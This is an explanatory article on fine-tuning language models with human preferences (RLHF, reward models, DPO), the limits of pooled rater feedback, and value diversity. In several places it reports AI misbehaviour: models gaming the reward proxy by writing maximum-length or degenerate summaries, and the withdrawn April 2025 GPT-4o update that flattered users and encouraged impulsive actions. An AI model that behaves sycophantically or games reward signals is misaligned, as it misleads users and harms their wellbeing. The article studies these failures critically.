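# Fine-tuning AI on human preferences: which values it encodes, and the limits of pooled feedback

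## How does fine-tuning on human preferences work?

Fine-tuning on human preferences changes how a large language model answers. A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Its developers first train it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the internet (pretraining), and then adjust its behaviour (post-training). In post-training, they can show people several answers to the same request, ask which is better, and make the model more likely to give answers of the preferred kind. The best-known form of this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to the legal essay *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026), RLHF and its descendants are the reason ChatGPT and similar systems refuse to help with crimes and explain the refusal in moral language. Because the choices come from particular people working under particular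 instructions, the method also determines, partly by accident, whose idea of a good answer the model follows.

### Example answers

A pretrained model continues text, and continuing a request is often different from fulfilling it. When OpenAI's pretrained model GPT-3 was asked in French for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced more writing exercises, including one for a story about a child curious about the games of the gods. A fine-tuned version, InstructGPT, wrote the frog story. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues chose this prompt to illustrate the change, and their fine-tuning procedure became the standard one.

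The team first trained GPT-3 to reproduce example answers written by about 40 contractors, using roughly 13,000 prompts. This step, called supervised fine-tuning, makes the model tend to answer prompts. It is expensive, and it works poorly for qualities such as tone or politeness, which have no single correct example to copy. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people usually find it much easier to compare two candidate answers than to write an ideal one, and the next step relies on this.

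### Comparisons and the reward model

Liu and colleagues give a very simple example of a comparison from PRISM, a public dataset of people's judgements on answers from many models. Somebody asked who the president of South Africa was. One model named Jacob Zuma, a former president. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking recent sources, and the person preferred that answer. The training data contain the prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer.

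OpenAI's raters (people recruited to judge answers for training) ranked between four and nine answers at a time, for about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then fitted a reward model to these comparisons, a second network that takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $r(x,y)$, predicting how much raters would like the answer. They built it by removing the supervised model's last layer, which produces words, and having the network output this number instead.

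Nobody tells the reward model what the scores should be, since raters only ever choose. The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical assumption from 1952 about paired comparisons:

$$P(a \text{ chosen over } b \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,a)}}{e^{r(x,a)}+e^{r(x,b)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,a)-r(x,b)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If answer $a$ scores 1 point more than answer $b$, the chance that a rater chooses $a$ is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 73%. With equal scores the chance is 50%, with a gap of 2 it is 88%, and with a gap of 3 it is 95%. Chess ratings work the same way, in that the odds of a win depend on the difference between the two players' ratings. A single score means nothing by itself, because adding 10 to every score for a prompt leaves every prediction unchanged.

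Fitting the reward model means finding scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For a winning answer $y_w$ and a losing answer $y_l$, the training procedure minimizes the average of the logistic loss

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the current scores put $a$ ahead by 1 and the rater chose $a$, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose $b$, the loss is 1.31 and the correction is larger. When 73 out of 100 raters choose $a$, the average loss is lowest when $a$ leads by about 1.

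### Optimizing the score, with a penalty

In the last step the language model practises. It writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring answers become more probable. No person needs to look at these answers. Ouyang and colleagues used about 31,000 further prompts without any human labels. The full objective has a second term:

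$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy from before preference tuning. The KL divergence measures how far apart their distributions of answers are. For each answer that $\pi$ writes, we divide its probability under $\pi$ by its probability under $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and take the logarithm, then average over the answers. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly training penalizes moving away from the reference model.

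Without that penalty, the results can be bizarre. In OpenAI's 2020 paper *Learning to summarize with human feedback*, one test post came from a 28-year-old man who wondered whether he was too old to take up gymnastics. A model trained too far towards a high score began its summary "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and ended it with swearing. The reward model had been trained on a limited sample of fairly ordinary summaries, and its scores stopped tracking human judgement once the language model's summaries no longer resembled them. The penalty also preserves variety, because without it a model can settle on one high-scoring answer to each prompt.

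A small $\lambda$ can turn a moderate majority among raters into near-certainty in the model's output. The objective has an exact solution, in which the tuned model's probability for each answer is proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}$. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to write $a$ or $b$, and $a$ scores 1 point more. With $\lambda=1$, the tuned model writes $a$ 73% of the time, matching the share of raters who prefer it. With $\lambda=0.1$, the odds in favour of $a$ rise to about 22,000 to 1. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that errors that look minor in the reward model can be amplified in the same way.

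### The same data without a reward model, or without human raters

The procedure so far needs a reward model, a reference model and a costly round of practice. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a shortcut, usually known as DPO. They started from the exact solution above and turned it round, so that the reward appears in terms of the tuned model:

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\lambda\log Z(x)$$

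$Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, which is far too expensive to compute. But the Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt, and $Z(x)$ is the same in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that a developer can apply directly to the language model:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

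Each update makes the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less so, with larger updates for pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round. A version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate. In tests on models of up to 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), DPO matched or beat standard RLHF on summarization and short dialogue. It needs much less computing than RLHF but makes the same statistical assumption, because the ratio of the two models' probabilities serves as the score.

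The rater can also be a language model. A developer may give the model two answers and a written rubric and have it mark the better one. Training then runs as before, but people write the rubric and make few or none of the individual choices. Constitutional AI, a method from the company Anthropic, works in roughly this way with a list of written principles. Using a model as the rater is attractive because it scales, but Caputo points out that developers then have two models to worry about, since they supervise one through the other.

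### From backflips to chatbots

RLHF began as a method for robots and video games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues wanted to train systems on tasks that people can recognize but cannot easily demonstrate or define. People watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. Across the experiments, people judged less than 1% of what the systems did. The team fitted rewards to these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, modified to assume a 10% chance that the rater had answered at random, because people still make mistakes when one clip is plainly better.

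By 2020 OpenAI had applied the method to summaries of Reddit posts, with about 80 contractors as raters. A 1.3-billion-parameter model tuned on their choices outperformed a 12-billion-parameter model trained only to imitate human summaries. The raters tended to prefer longer summaries, and the models drifted to the maximum length allowed. Length explained less than half of the gain. After controlling for length, people preferred a larger tuned model's summaries to the human-written ones 65% of the time, down from 70%. OpenAI cautioned that the method can optimize a behaviour somebody has already defined, but cannot determine what that behaviour should be.

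In 2022, InstructGPT extended the approach to almost any prompt a customer might write. Raters preferred the answers of its smallest version to those of the original GPT-3, which had over 100 times as many parameters. When the two models were the same size, raters preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time.

### What comparisons contribute in 2026

Post-training now uses other signals alongside human choices. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes three kinds of reward. The first is human feedback. The second comes from automatic checks, mostly in mathematics and programming, where software can test an answer, for instance against a known solution. The third comes from rubrics, where an AI judge assesses an answer on a list of explicit criteria and the developer combines the results into a single number.

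Laboratories' own documents describe what goes into fine-tuning but not in what proportions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that post-training aims to make the model behave in line with the values in Claude's constitution, a document that the company says plays a crucial role in training. Anthropic also engages workers through outside platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", so people still choose between answers. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which covers an earlier generation of Google's models, lists human-preference data alongside example instructions and data for reinforcement learning.

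It is less clear how much OpenAI still relies on human comparisons. The account of training in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers reinforcement learning for reasoning and adherence to written policies but doesn't mention human comparisons. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists data sources including users' interactions with its products (subject to opt-outs), material from vendors and experienced professionals, and text generated by earlier models. Neither document establishes that OpenAI has stopped using comparisons.

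Human preferences probably matter most where no automatic check exists. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), an essay on the company's written specification of model behaviour, contrasts fields with objective criteria for success, such as mathematics, with questions that have no morally correct answer everyone can agree on. A program can verify a sum, but somebody has to judge whether a reply about abortion or a family quarrel is good, whether that judgement enters through a comparison, a rubric or a specification.

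### Whose judgement?

At least four groups have a stake in that judgement, and the phrase "human preferences" tends to obscure the differences between them. Raters make the choices, and the company hires them and writes their instructions. Users ask the finished model questions, sometimes through a product that another business has built on it. Other people never use the model but are affected by it, for example when someone uses it to write about them.

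InstructGPT shows how far these groups can diverge. The raters had to infer what a customer wanted from the prompt alone, without seeing where the answer would appear. A customer running a platform might want replies that keep people on it, which those people might not want. OpenAI's researchers wrote the guidelines and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. During training, they prioritized helpfulness even when a request was potentially harmful. For the final evaluation, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, so a rater who followed the instructions could choose differently than in training.

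Such instructions affect how the model answers. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT accepted the premise, reported what "some experts" believed about it, and left the matter to each individual. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the model hedged like this partly because they had told raters to reward epistemic humility, or openness about the limits of one's knowledge. The raters passed on a value the company held, but the model learned a distorted version of it.

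People affected by the model have no say in its fine-tuning unless they are hired as raters. Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may be right to give raters from a minority group more weight when a text strongly affects that group, but the standard loss does not weight raters by group.

### One score for everybody

The reward $r(x,y)$ depends only on the prompt and the answer, not on who is judging or who is asking. Suppose again that 73 choices out of 100 favour answer $a$. The raters might all share one taste and sometimes slip, or 73 of them might firmly prefer $a$ while 27 just as firmly prefer $b$. Both cases produce the same reward gap of about 1 point and the same trained model. It would seldom have been possible to distinguish them in InstructGPT's data, because most comparisons had only one labeller. Where the team did check agreement, raters agreed with one another a little under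 three quarters of the time.

Treating a rater's unusual choice as a mistake does little harm when the question is factual, such as who is president of South Africa. On a contested question, doing so is a way of combining opposed views, one the developer may never have consciously chosen. Halpern and colleagues describe the premise behind this treatment, which is that raters are interchangeable and their disagreements are noisy readings of a common truth. Standard RLHF and DPO both rest on that premise, so they assume that one score function fits everybody.

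## What does a rater's choice record, and what does it leave out?

Preference data lose information even with only one rater. Suppose a user describes a plan to open a café and asks what the model thinks of it. Answer $a$ is warm and encouraging, while answer $b$ points out that the rent is higher than the expected takings. If the rater picks $a$, the training data include that choice but not the reason for it.

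### Judging without being able to explain

For many purposes, it is enough to record which answer a rater preferred. People trained a simulated robot to do a backflip without a formula for a good one, because they could recognize one when they saw it. Much of what makes an answer good can be judged the same way. A rater can notice that a condolence letter is stiff, or that an explanation talks down to the reader, without being able to state the rule it breaks. Comparisons record these judgments and the reward model learns the pattern from them, which is a large part of why the method worked.

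*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which criticizes fine-tuning on human preferences, describes raters' choices as "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments. A rater assesses, for example, how well an answer follows the instructions, not how good it is overall. In a narrow task such as planning a trip or checking mathematics homework, people usually know how to trade time against comfort, or correctness against brevity, so a single score can summarize the result reasonably well.

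*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) gives three conditions for a choice to be good evidence of what somebody prefers. Raters must share an understanding of what they are judging, their views must persist over time, and the rating task must not distort those views. The team thinks many comparisons between a clearly better and a clearly worse answer meet these conditions. The café question probably doesn't meet them.

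### The missing reason, conditions and second thoughts

The rater may have picked the encouraging answer because it was kind, because it was shorter, or because the plan looked sound. Each reason has different implications for how the reward model should score answers to other prompts. If the rater valued kindness, the model should also favour gentle answers to bereaved people, but it shouldn't learn that preference from a rater who simply misjudged the plan's finances. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that without knowing the reasons behind a preference, we are unlikely to predict how it extends to new options in a way the person would endorse.

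The same gap between choice and motive exists outside AI. *Private and Public Preferences*, an essay on the economic theory that actions reveal preferences, gives the example of a person who joins a riot against the government. Joining shows that the person would rather riot than not, but it doesn't show that they want a new government, because they may think it is dangerous not to join.

A choice also leaves out the conditions under which the rater would have chosen differently. The rater might have preferred the blunt answer had they known that the user was about to invest their life savings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking people whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most saying yes. The answers are useful evidence of what people would enjoy, but a reward model trained on them has no information about whether people think such a model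 should exist once they consider the law and the writers.

The choice also leaves out what the rater would think after reflection, perhaps the next day, having checked the café's figures. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) warns that because preferences change, a system fitted to them at one moment can misrepresent a person's longer-term commitments. One response is to aim for the preferences a person would have if they were better informed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider this only a partial solution. Some experiences, such as taking up a new way of life, change a person's values without making them better informed, and people can also adapt their wishes to oppressive circumstances. In such cases somebody has to decide which of the person's preferences the system should follow.

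A comparison also doesn't record whether either answer was acceptable. A choice between two excellent replies looks the same in the data as a choice between two terrible ones. The choice also can't indicate a preference for an answer that neither model wrote, or, by itself, how much better the chosen answer was.

### Are preferences values?

A preference is a ranking of options, while a value is something a person takes to matter, such as honesty or health. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences cannot stand in for values. They call preference a "thin" concept because it contains only the idea that one option is better than another, whereas a "thick" concept such as honesty both describes a way of behaving and evaluates it. On their account, people evaluate options by several values, weigh those values against one another where they can, and then choose. The same choice can come from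 quite different values.

Sometimes a person cannot weigh two options against each other. For example, somebody may have to choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and emigrating to a country with material security but no political freedom. They may prefer neither option, yet not find the two equally good. A score function cannot represent this, because equal scores mean the options are equally good and unequal scores mean one is better. A rater who has to pick one will still produce a label, but *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) argues that when a choice is hard in this sense, there is no preference for the data to reveal.

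AI researchers often don't distinguish values from preferences. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that 79% neither defined nor described values, and 82% used preferences as a proxy for them. The 82% is probably higher than the figure for the whole field, because the sample came from papers that cite four well-known works on alignment, at least three of which use human feedback to train models. Still, researchers who promise alignment with values but measure only choices should give an argument connecting the two.

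The argument for inferring values from choices is older than AI. Nobody can observe a value directly, and what people say about their values is often vague or self-flattering, so choices may be the best evidence we have. Economists have a stronger version, revealed preference theory, which holds that a preference is just a pattern in behaviour. Thoma (2020), in *In defence of revealed preference theory*, argues that critics have shown only that the theorist must say something about the chooser's mental states to specify which options the person is choosing between. This concession matters a great deal for preference data. A rater who picks a fluent answer containing an error they missed believes they are choosing a fluent, correct answer. To interpret the choice, we need to know what they believed, and the dataset doesn't record it.

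Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the opposite view, that preferences are real states of mind which scientists infer from behaviour, much as physicists infer electrons. If they are right, a choice is a measurement of a preference and can be accurate or inaccurate.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take a similar position. They see raters' choices as data from which a model learns some approximation of a standard such as helpfulness or harmlessness, and they object to treating the choices as the goal. They propose aligning an assistant with an agreed ideal of what a good assistant does. Comparisons can still be useful on this view, but their argument undermines the inference from "raters chose this" to "this is what people value". RLHF makes that inference hard to avoid, because training pushes the model towards whatever raises the score, including behaviour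 that scores well only because of measurement errors, so the size of those errors matters.

### How often do people agree, even with themselves?

Raters for InstructGPT agreed with one another a little under three quarters of the time, but agreement can be much lower. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge pairs of responses from Anthropic's public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Their choices matched the existing labels 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Wu reports that Anthropic's own researchers agreed with its raters 63% of the time.

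Such disagreement between raters may not come only from different values, because people are also inconsistent in their own choices. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people repeated some of their comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68%. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better".

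If a rater has a fixed favourite in every pair and picks it with probability $p$, independently each time, the rater will repeat an earlier choice with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$, which equals 0.68 when $p=0.8$. Two raters with identical tastes and the same error rate would also agree only 68% of the time. So we can learn very little from an agreement rate of 63% or 73% about how far raters' values differ, unless we also know how consistent each rater is. Most datasets don't contain the repeated questions needed to measure that consistency.

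Ghafouri and colleagues looked for repeated ratings in two datasets that contain some. In PRISM, the same person scored a chatbot's routine reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. Another rater scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The team suggests that this second rater did have relevant views, but saw the neutrality first as balance and later as evasion. The person rating the greeting probably had no view to measure. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people asked about an unfamiliar issue will often give an answer to be cooperative, and a different one months later.

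Wording can also affect a rater's score. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people score how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to another with essentially the same meaning. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of the scores differed by more than 30 points. These are striking examples from a small number of prompts, so they are better evidence that the problem exists than of how common it is.

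Averaging over many raters would remove random errors, but Ghafouri and colleagues found that raters' errors leaned in one direction. The more consistent half of PluriHarms raters scored requests about 13 points more harmful than the other half did, and removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The consistent raters were not necessarily right, since someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

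### Differences that raters don't notice

Raters make other errors because they have limited time, and it is much easier to see that an answer is long, fluent and confident than to check whether it is true. In 2020, OpenAI's raters preferred longer summaries, and the models learned to write them.

Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, separates two situations that look identical in the data. Two answers may be "hard because close", meaning that they are about equally good. Or they may be "hard because hidden", meaning that one is much better but the rater can't easily tell. Xing writes the log-odds of choosing one answer over another as

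$$\ell=\eta+\beta\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in value that the rater would see after careful thought, and $\eta$ is a default pull, for instance towards the answer that comes first. The inverse temperature $\beta$ measures how reliably the rater picks the better answer. Standard reward modelling assumes that $\eta$ is zero and $\beta$ is the same for every pair. Xing lets $\beta$ vary with how much of the relevant difference the rater notices.

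A trivial difference that is easy to see ($\Delta=0.2$, $\beta=1$) and a large one that is hard to see ($\Delta=4$, $\beta=0.05$) both give $\ell=0.2$, so 55% of choices favour the better answer in each case. The reward model learns a small gap in both. More comparisons make the 55% estimate more precise but don't reveal which situation produced it. When $\beta$ is small, halving it roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed to determine which answer is better, even if $\beta$ is known.

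Uneven attention can also make the fitted scores rank answers in the wrong order. In one of Xing's examples, $A$ is the best of three answers, $B$ is second and $C$ is worst, but the advantages of $A$ are hard to spot. With one choice of numbers, raters prefer $A$ to $B$ 60% of the time, $A$ to $C$ 60% of the time, and $B$ to $C$ 88% of the time. The majority is right about every pair, but if the three pairs are equally common, the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores are about 1.1 for $B$, 1.0 for $A$ and 0 for $C$. $B$ scores higher than $A$, even though raters usually prefer $A$ to $B$, because $B$ beats $C$ by a much wider margin than $A$ does.

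Xing tested for this kind of pattern in 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models. In the votes, 4.2% of the structure was circular in a way that no single set of scores can reproduce, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from sampling noise. The excess is statistically significant but small, and a single set of scores described most of the structure well. Xing also points out that pooling different voters and prompts can create such circles, so the result is consistent with limited attention but doesn't establish it as the cause.

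### A flattering model

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it was too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. The company worried about the effects on people's mental health and about their emotional reliance on the model.

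The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also believes that user feedback probably made the flattery worse, because such feedback can favour agreeable answers.

OpenAI's automated evaluations of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test in the release process specifically tracked flattery. OpenAI went with the users' positive response over the testers' unease and launched the model. The rollout began on April 24 and finished the next day. On April 27, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on April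 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to treat problems of personality and behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the user metrics look good.

The company made several changes at once, so its own diagnosis can't isolate how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. Those ratings also came from users reacting to their own conversations, whereas paid raters compare answers to other people's prompts. But the case shows how a gap between people's immediate reactions and their considered judgments can persist in a finished product. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys hearing that their café will succeed may well press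 thumbs-up, and may feel differently six months later.

### What reward models learn from these choices

There is encouraging evidence that reward models rely less on style than all this would suggest. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) studied two small open-source reward models, one from before and one from after training on Anthropic's dataset of 160,800 comparisons. They had GPT-4 Turbo label every text for 19 features, such as harmlessness, eloquence and positive tone. They then estimated each feature's "feature imprint", which is how many points of reward it added when the other features were held constant.

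Harmlessness lowered the reward by 0.85 points before the model was trained on the comparisons and raised it by 2.09 points afterwards, on a scale running from about −8.5 to 6.2. The effect of eloquence on the reward fell from 1.40 to 0.81 points. So the choices taught the model roughly what Anthropic wanted and reduced the effect of eloquence, but didn't eliminate it.

The team also measured "alignment resistance", the share of pairs in which the trained reward model gives the higher score to the answer the human rejected. This share fell from 43% before training to 26% after. In 8% of all pairs, the model agreed with the human before training but not after.

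The label may often be at fault in these cases, though the word "resistance" suggests that the model is. A rater who picks their favourite 80% of the time, as in the calculation above, would disagree with a perfect reward model on 20% of pairs. GPT-4 Turbo's judgements also suggest that some labels are at fault. It found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of pairs. In the rest, it agreed with the human on 86% of the pairs that both reward models got "right", but on only 34% of those that both got "wrong". This is suggestive rather than conclusive, since language models may make the same mistakes, and Revel and colleagues themselves warn about the circularity of using one to assess another.

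Style still had some influence. When the team had another model rewrite a sample of the texts while preserving their meaning, agreement with the human choices fell from 74% to 71%. Tone was the only significant cause. If the preferred answer became less positive, or the rejected one became more positive, the odds of a new mismatch with the human choice rose by 12 or 13%.

Length seems to affect a reward model's scores most when the labels are poor. Wu trained reward models on the same dataset after randomly swapping some of the winners and losers. With correct labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its score was 0.16. With half the labels swapped, so that they contained no information, it was 0.39. A developer might not notice when the labels start to get worse, because swapping 10% of them reduced the model's accuracy by less than one percentage point.

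A different problem arises when several answers are acceptable. Malaysia's independence, for example, can be dated to 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or to 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 20 Malaysians three answers to each question and let them accept as many as they liked. Raters accepted more than one answer in 70% of cases. The researchers call it "preference-validity compression" when training reduces such a set of acceptable answers to a single winner.

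Their main result is that on 79% of 107 prompts, at least two answers were each accepted by at least two of the three raters. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the raters accepted 65% of all the answers they saw, and accepting answers at random at that rate would produce the same result on about 80% of prompts. The raters' written comments are better evidence. For example, on a prompt about using Malay in a private company, all three raters accepted an answer with practical advice, and two also accepted one that explained the tension between national identity and office norms.

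Chua and colleagues didn't train a reward model. A reward model wouldn't necessarily discard the second answer, since it can give both a high score. The second answer is lost later, when a small penalty weight $\lambda$ makes the fine-tuned model almost certain to give whichever answer scores modestly higher. A forced choice makes this more likely, because it records a winner and a loser even when the rater would have been happy with either.

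### Can better questions fix this?

Researchers can ask raters for the reasons behind their choices. Chua and colleagues learned a good deal this way, but explanations have a serious weakness, because people can justify a choice they didn't make. In Wu's study, people chose between two answers and then had to justify their choice. On 200 occasions, Wu secretly swapped in the answer they had rejected, and they failed to notice 91% of the time. One participant had chosen an answer that connected Lucifer's title "morning star" with the planet Venus. When shown the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

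This makes a fluent explanation weak evidence of what produced the choice. It doesn't prove that the participants' original choices were arbitrary, and some of this is poor memory, since they could no longer see the two answers side by side. Wu suggests having raters commit to explicit criteria before they choose, which seems more promising than asking them afterwards.

Rating the answers on several criteria would record more information in the café example. Answer $a$ could score well for warmth and $b$ for accuracy, and a developer could give accuracy more weight when money is at stake. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss systems of this kind, with a separate reward model for each value and weights that depend on the context. Somebody still has to choose the weights, and the criteria can mean different things to different people. Ghafouri and colleagues note that one rater may take "helpful"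 to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Repeating the question won't reveal this difference, because each rater may answer consistently.

Clearer instructions can tell raters which meaning to use, but the raters' choices then reflect the developer's standard more and their own less. Raters can also apply an instruction in ways its writers didn't intend. OpenAI suspected that InstructGPT hedged too much on simple questions partly because raters had been asked to reward epistemic humility. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider an explicit standard an advantage, provided that the people it affects have a say in it.

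Developers can also select data more carefully, for example by repeating a small share of the questions to check consistency or by letting raters say that they have no view. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tested its models only on comparisons that raters had marked "much better". This removes a lot of noise, but it may also remove the subtle cases that Xing considers most important for safety, where one answer is much worse and the rater barely notices. Xing proposes testing whether more time, better information or help from an AI system lets raters see the difference in those cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

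## Can raters express values that the offered answers do not contain?

Even a consistent and attentive rater can choose only among the answers shown. Suppose someone writes to a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One person would want a reply that draws on their faith, and another would want a secular reply about giving grief time. If the model writes only secular replies, both have to pick one, and their choices may look identical. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) use this example in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* to introduce a large Meta study of how the candidate set (the answers shown to a rater for one prompt) limits what preference data can teach a model.

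The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the difference between the two replies' scores, so comparing two secular replies gives no direct information about how a religious one should score. The reward model will still score a religious reply, but it extrapolates from other prompts and from what the network learned earlier.

Collecting more comparisons of the same kind is an inefficient remedy. If a model writes a religious reply 4% of the time, four independent samples will include at least one only about 15% of the time ($1-0.96^4$). In the other 85%, a religious rater cannot express a preference for such a reply. Near-identical answers in a set can also skew the scores of the other answers.

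### What people choose when the answers differ

Zhang and colleagues tested what people would choose when the answers did differ in values. They wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom", and had Meta's Llama 3.3 70B generate answers reflecting different values. For each prompt they selected three of these answers by hand, one from each end of a value dimension and one balanced between them, and added the model's ordinary answer as a fourth option. The polling company YouGov recruited a nationally representative sample of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of the prompts and picked a favourite answer to each.

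About 70% of the prompts used two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Traditional values emphasize religion, ties between parents and children, deference to authority and national pride. Secular-rational values emphasize reason and individual choice, and are linked with more acceptance of social change. The second runs from survival to self-expression values. Survival values put economic and physical security first, and are linked with low trust and low tolerance. Self-expression values prioritize individual autonomy, environmental protection, gender equality, acceptance of foreigners and gay people, and a say in public decisions.

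A secular-rational or self-expression answer counted as 1, a balanced one as 0.5, and a traditional or survival one as 0. Each person's score on a dimension was the average for the answers they chose. In all five countries the scores centred near 0.5 and spread widely in every direction. The countries looked similar, perhaps because the prompts were about everyday matters, whereas the World Values Survey includes questions about God and abortion.

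The spread in individual scores is less informative than it looks because each score rests on few choices. The main results exclude every case in which a participant picked the ordinary Llama answer, which happened 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. If the prompts were split evenly between the two dimensions, an American's score on each rested on about three choices. With so few, a participant picking at random among the three curated answers would score away from the exact centre about three quarters of the time. The survey is better evidence that traditional and survival answers are popular when offered than of how far individuals differ.

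People also chose the ordinary answer more often than the 25% expected from random picking. Including those choices shifts their scores towards self-expression but leaves them balanced between traditional and secular-rational values.

### How 21 models answered the same prompts

The team then had 21 models answer the prompts freely. GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced one that people had seen and judged which was more secular-rational and which was more in line with self-expression. It agreed with the researchers' labels on the curated answers 80–84% of the time for the secular-rational dimension and 88–91% for self-expression.

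In English, nearly all the models' scores leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. This lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values. Asked to introduce an essay on Wikipedia, a small Llama model mentioned civic engagement and inclusivity in English, but saving time and removing economic barriers in Hindi.

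Zhang and colleagues report that the models' English answers matched only 41% of human preference scores. They took the lowest model score on each dimension and counted the people who scored at least that high on both. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both. These people didn't necessarily dislike the models' answers, and the 41% would probably be higher if the team had counted choices of the ordinary Llama answer. The models date from early 2025 or before, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro among the newest, so the figure doesn't describe the models of late 2026.

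### Asking one model for four different answers

Developers usually build a candidate set by sampling each answer independently, with some randomness in word choice. On average across models, a set of four such answers included at least one traditional answer for 15% of prompts and at least one survival answer for 30%. Adding more randomness didn't reliably help, because answers can vary in wording while expressing the same values.

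Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in the set makes similar ones less likely. They do this by asking a single model to write "four responses that represent diverse values" in one go. Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and coverage of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction named neither. So the models could write the missing answers but seldom did so by default.

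Given the prompt "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four independently sampled replies with "Of course!" and asked what was on the user's mind. When asked for replies that express diverse values, it suggested in one that chatting might be another way to delay, and in another that life isn't all about productivity.

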